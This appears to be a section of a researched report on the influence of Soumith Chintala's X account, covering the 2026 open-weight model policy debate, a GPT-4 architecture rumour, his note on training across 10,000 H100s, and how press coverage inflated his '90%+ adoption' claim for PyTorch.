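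Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate position on 27 July. Anthropic opposes banning open-weight models as a category. It wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei doubts that open models favour defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This is a gap in the industry letter, whose argument about attackers and defenders is nearly all about computers. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but vaccinating a country takes much longer. The Thinking Machines policy mentions "similar tradeoffs" in chemistry and biology but does not address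 this difference either.

Anthropic's critics thought its position was less moderate than it sounded. Masnick (2026) accused the company, in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Using the same testing rules for open and closed models would also burden open ones more, because a closed developer can fix weak safeguards after launch, while an open developer has to show that its model is safe with no safeguards at all. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether that is unfair or simply reflects a greater risk.

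Thinking Machines published its policy four days after Anthropic's statement. Both companies agree that a developer should test a capable model before releasing it. Anthropic wants the law to require this, whereas Thinking Machines described what it would do voluntarily, by a standard it sets itself.

Neither Thinking Machines nor Chintala appears among the letter's signatories as of 3 August. The list consists of organisations, so Chintala's absence means nothing. The company's absence doesn't mean much either, because on 27 July it became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group started by Nvidia that wants regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company was less sure that open models are defensive assets in its own policy four days later.

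## How much influence does the account have on people who build AI?

Chintala's account has a large audience that includes some of the best-known people in AI, but there is little evidence that his posts change how anyone builds it. They have had a clearer effect on what journalists and bloggers repeat. PyTorch has influenced AI developers far more than anything he has posted, and people can use it without agreeing with him.

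### Followers

In mid-2026 the account had about 311,000 followers, including Yann LeCun; Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI group; and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who led the creation of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped start the neural network boom.

A follower count doesn't show how many people read a post, because X chooses what to put in each person's feed, and some followers are bots or have stopped using the site. The count also doesn't show how many followers build AI rather than invest in it, write about it or hope to get a job in it. People also follow accounts they disagree with.

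Chintala's famous followers are weaker evidence of the account's influence than they seem. LeCun has known him since New York University and might well follow him whatever he posted. AI Accelerator Institute's *25 AI engineers you should be following in 2026* puts Chintala at number 19, so at least one publisher with an audience of engineers thinks he is worth reading. But his entry opens with his role in PyTorch, which would earn him a place on most such lists even if he posted very little.

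PyTorch's developers couldn't tell from GitHub stars how many people used the library, because people click stars to bookmark a project. Chintala ignored stars and looked for people writing code with PyTorch, by searching public code for the line "import torch" and checking how often research papers cited the library. The equivalent for an X account would be posts that someone acted on, which are much harder to find.

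### How PyTorch built a following

Even the code searches lagged behind users' needs by about six months, and they couldn't show whether people found the library pleasant to use or easy to debug. So Chintala read users' posts closely, more than 50 a day on the forums alone by the end. Nearly all the core developers also talked to users a lot, so they came to share a sense of what needed fixing first. In the Weights & Biases podcast interview *Exploring PyTorch and Open Source Communities*, Chintala again discussed engagement with users as a better measure of success than hard numbers.

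The team also used social media to promote things people showed off having made with PyTorch, according to Lightspeed. This gave those users an audience and showed everyone else what the library could do. Over time people began to think of themselves as PyTorch users and to answer one another's questions in public, so someone with an obscure error could usually find the solution by searching.

For a long time the project offered no prizes or bounties. Chintala thought that paying people to take part would irreversibly change the community's culture, and he wanted them to join because they liked the product. Public attention was one of the few rewards the team gave.

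All this probably helped PyTorch spread, but nobody can say by how much. The library's design and Facebook's money also helped. Much of the influence in those years went the other way, with users' posts changing what Chintala's team built.

He has since been fairly careful about what he promotes. With the Genesis simulator, for example, he read the code first. That makes his recommendations worth more than an ordinary repost, though there is no count of how many people have adopted a tool because he recommended it.

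### A rumour about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or design. On 20 June George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said it was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion weights each, which would make about 1.76 trillion in all. Chintala backed this up on X later the same day, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*.

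That newsletter relied on his post, naming Hotz and Chintala as its two explicit sources. It called them "robust but not OpenAI staff" and warned readers that the story was still a rumour. KDnuggets, a website for data scientists, told the story in August in *GPT-4* (2023), partly in the same words, so its article isn't a second confirmation that Chintala said this.

Chintala did not start the rumour. Weights & Biases' *AI Expert Speculates on GPT 4 Architecture* credits Hotz with even one of its stranger details, that GPT-4 might go over each answer 16 times. Chintala made the rumour more credible, because he had built the software that most AI researchers used and readers could assume he knew people with inside knowledge. But he worked for Meta, a competitor, and had no direct access to GPT-4. If he and Hotz had heard the story from the same person, his agreement added very little evidence.

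The rumour did reach people who were building AI. On 24 August, Willison (2023) wrote in *airoboros LMoE* that GPT-4 was "strongly rumoured" to have this design. He pointed to airoboros, a free fine-tuning system whose new release used a similar design, as the first open-source version he had seen.

But Willison does not mention Chintala, and mixtures of experts were not a new idea. The developer of airoboros could have got the idea from Hotz, someone repeating him, or older research. The post clearly influenced a newsletter's coverage and may have had a small influence on what one programmer built.

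### How to use 10,000 chips

On 30 September 2024 François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, wrote on X that he had "absolutely no clue" how anyone trains a single model on 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that large AI companies were then using. His friend Chintala replied with *How to train a model on 10k H100 GPUs?* (Chintala, 2024), which he describes as a quick note on what engineers who do such work already know.

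Engineers first divide the work among the chips. They can give each group of chips different training examples, split one layer of the network across several chips, or put different layers on different chips, and they combine these methods until every chip is busy. Because memory is tight, the chips discard some intermediate results and recompute them when needed. This takes extra computation but makes room for more examples at a time.

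Chips working on different examples each calculate their own changes to the weights, and the system then has to add these up before the next step. If the chips add their results in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, 10,000 of them need only 14 rounds. They can also save time by sending the changes for one layer while they are still calculating the changes for the layer before it.

Hardware fails often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a group of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours, not counting cables and network cards. The system therefore saves the model as often as it can. Each chip quickly copies its share of the weights to the computer's ordinary memory, and the computer moves the copy to disk while training continues. A single bit of memory can also flip at random and ruin a training run with no warning, and Chintala notes that the H100 lacks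 the circuits to detect the resulting calculation errors.

The account is most useful in cases like this. Fleuret is an expert, but he didn't know something that engineers at a few rich companies took for granted. Chintala wrote it down for anyone to read, which he thinks closed labs should do more often.

It is unknown whether the note changed anyone's work, since an engineer who saved a week because of it would have no particular reason to say so. Few readers could follow it exactly, because 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million at an assumed $25,000 each, but most of the methods also help on smaller systems. The note was also good publicity for Meta and PyTorch, since all four items of further reading came from Meta or the PyTorch project.

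### "90%+ adoption in AI"

The effect of Chintala's departure post of 6 November 2025 is easier to trace because the post included an unsourced figure, "90%+ adoption in AI".

News sites quickly reported this. Blockchain.News' *PyTorch Creator Soumith Chintala Steps Down* (2025), published the same day and based on his X post, changed it to over 90% adoption "among AI practitioners and enterprises". The American Bazaar, which used his LinkedIn version, wrote of "90% adoption in AI research and production" and called the library's reach "near-total". New India Abroad's *Indian American AI pioneer Soumith Chintala to leave Meta* more carefully left the number inside a quotation. Some of the coverage focused more on Chintala himself. Fields' *PyTorch co-creator steps down from foundation, leaves Meta* led with his wish to do something "small".

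Within days, two publications had turned a loose boast in Chintala's farewell message into more specific claims about the industry. Neither claim follows from what he wrote. Shares of practitioners, companies and research can differ, so PyTorch could have 90% of one and much less of another.

If nine of ten AI labs trained their models with PyTorch on 1,000 chips each, and the tenth used something else on 21,000 chips, PyTorch would have 90% of the labs but only 30% of the chips. Google is a little like the tenth lab, because it trained its first Gemini models with its own library, JAX.

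Towards AI's *AI Framework Wars* reports a lower figure: 70% of research papers on the website Papers With Code used PyTorch, up from 62% in 2022. This is the nearest thing to an outside measurement, but it is not fully independent because Meta owned the website. The site also concentrated on papers with public code, so the figure leaves out most of what companies build in private, where PyTorch's share could be higher or lower.

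Towards AI lists this beside a figure of 8.41% for TensorFlow, but the two percentages can't be compared. The TensorFlow figure is from a 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers of every kind, most of whom have never trained a neural network.

The PyTorch Foundation (2026), the part of the Linux Foundation that now looks after the library, gives no adoption rate in its review of 2025, though it includes many other statistics, such as 16 new members and more than 3,400 people at its main conference. One might expect it to publish the 90% figure if good data supported it. PyTorch is very probably the most popular library in AI research, and 90% may be right by some measure, but nobody seems to have shown which measure.

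### Users who don't agree with him

Even if the 90% figure were well measured, it would not show how many people share Chintala's views on open AI, because engineers can use an open library to build closed models. Lightspeed lists ChatGPT among the products that rely partly on PyTorch, but OpenAI does not release the weights of its main models.

Most people have practical reasons for choosing PyTorch. An engineer on the project, quoted in a recruitment article by Meta (2025), says companies adopt it because they can share code quickly and write in Python without the framework interfering. Others use it because their university course did, or because the code they want to build on does.

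The companies that pay for PyTorch have practical reasons too. Automatically testing changes to the library costs more than $1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation. Meta and Amazon's cloud business pay the most, followed by Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia and AMD are rivals, and each has an interest in PyTorch running well on its own chips. Nvidia and Meta showed their support for open weights by signing the July 2026 letter in favour of them, but their spending on PyTorch would be much the same if they had refused to sign.

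Chintala recalls that a couple of very important members of the Torch community opposed moving to Python, the decision that made PyTorch possible. He concluded that people in an open-source project don't all stand for the same things. Since even the contributors disagreed about the programming language, there is no reason to expect millions of users to agree about AI policy.

PyTorch itself has mattered to people. In his farewell, Chintala describes a graduate student who approached him at a conference in 2017, close to tears. The student had been stuck for three years, and after three months with PyTorch was ready to graduate. No known post has had as large an effect, and PyTorch could have helped the student even if they had never seen the account.

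Chintala also had influence outside X. He wrote in the same post that his job at Meta put every major AI company and chip maker on speed dial, and that this kind of power was hard to give up. A phone call from the head of PyTorch could change a chip maker's plans more directly than a post to 311,000 people. His job at Thinking Machines Lab also matters more than the account. Developers could download Inkling 2 Small because the company published its weights, and his post of 5 November 2026 only announced that it would.

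The account is not known to have influenced policy. No law, government report or official speech is known to cite it, and the prominent voices in the July 2026 argument over Chinese open-weight models were companies and their chief executives. Officials or their advisers may read Chintala without saying so, but most of his known posts are about software and would give them little to use in writing a law.
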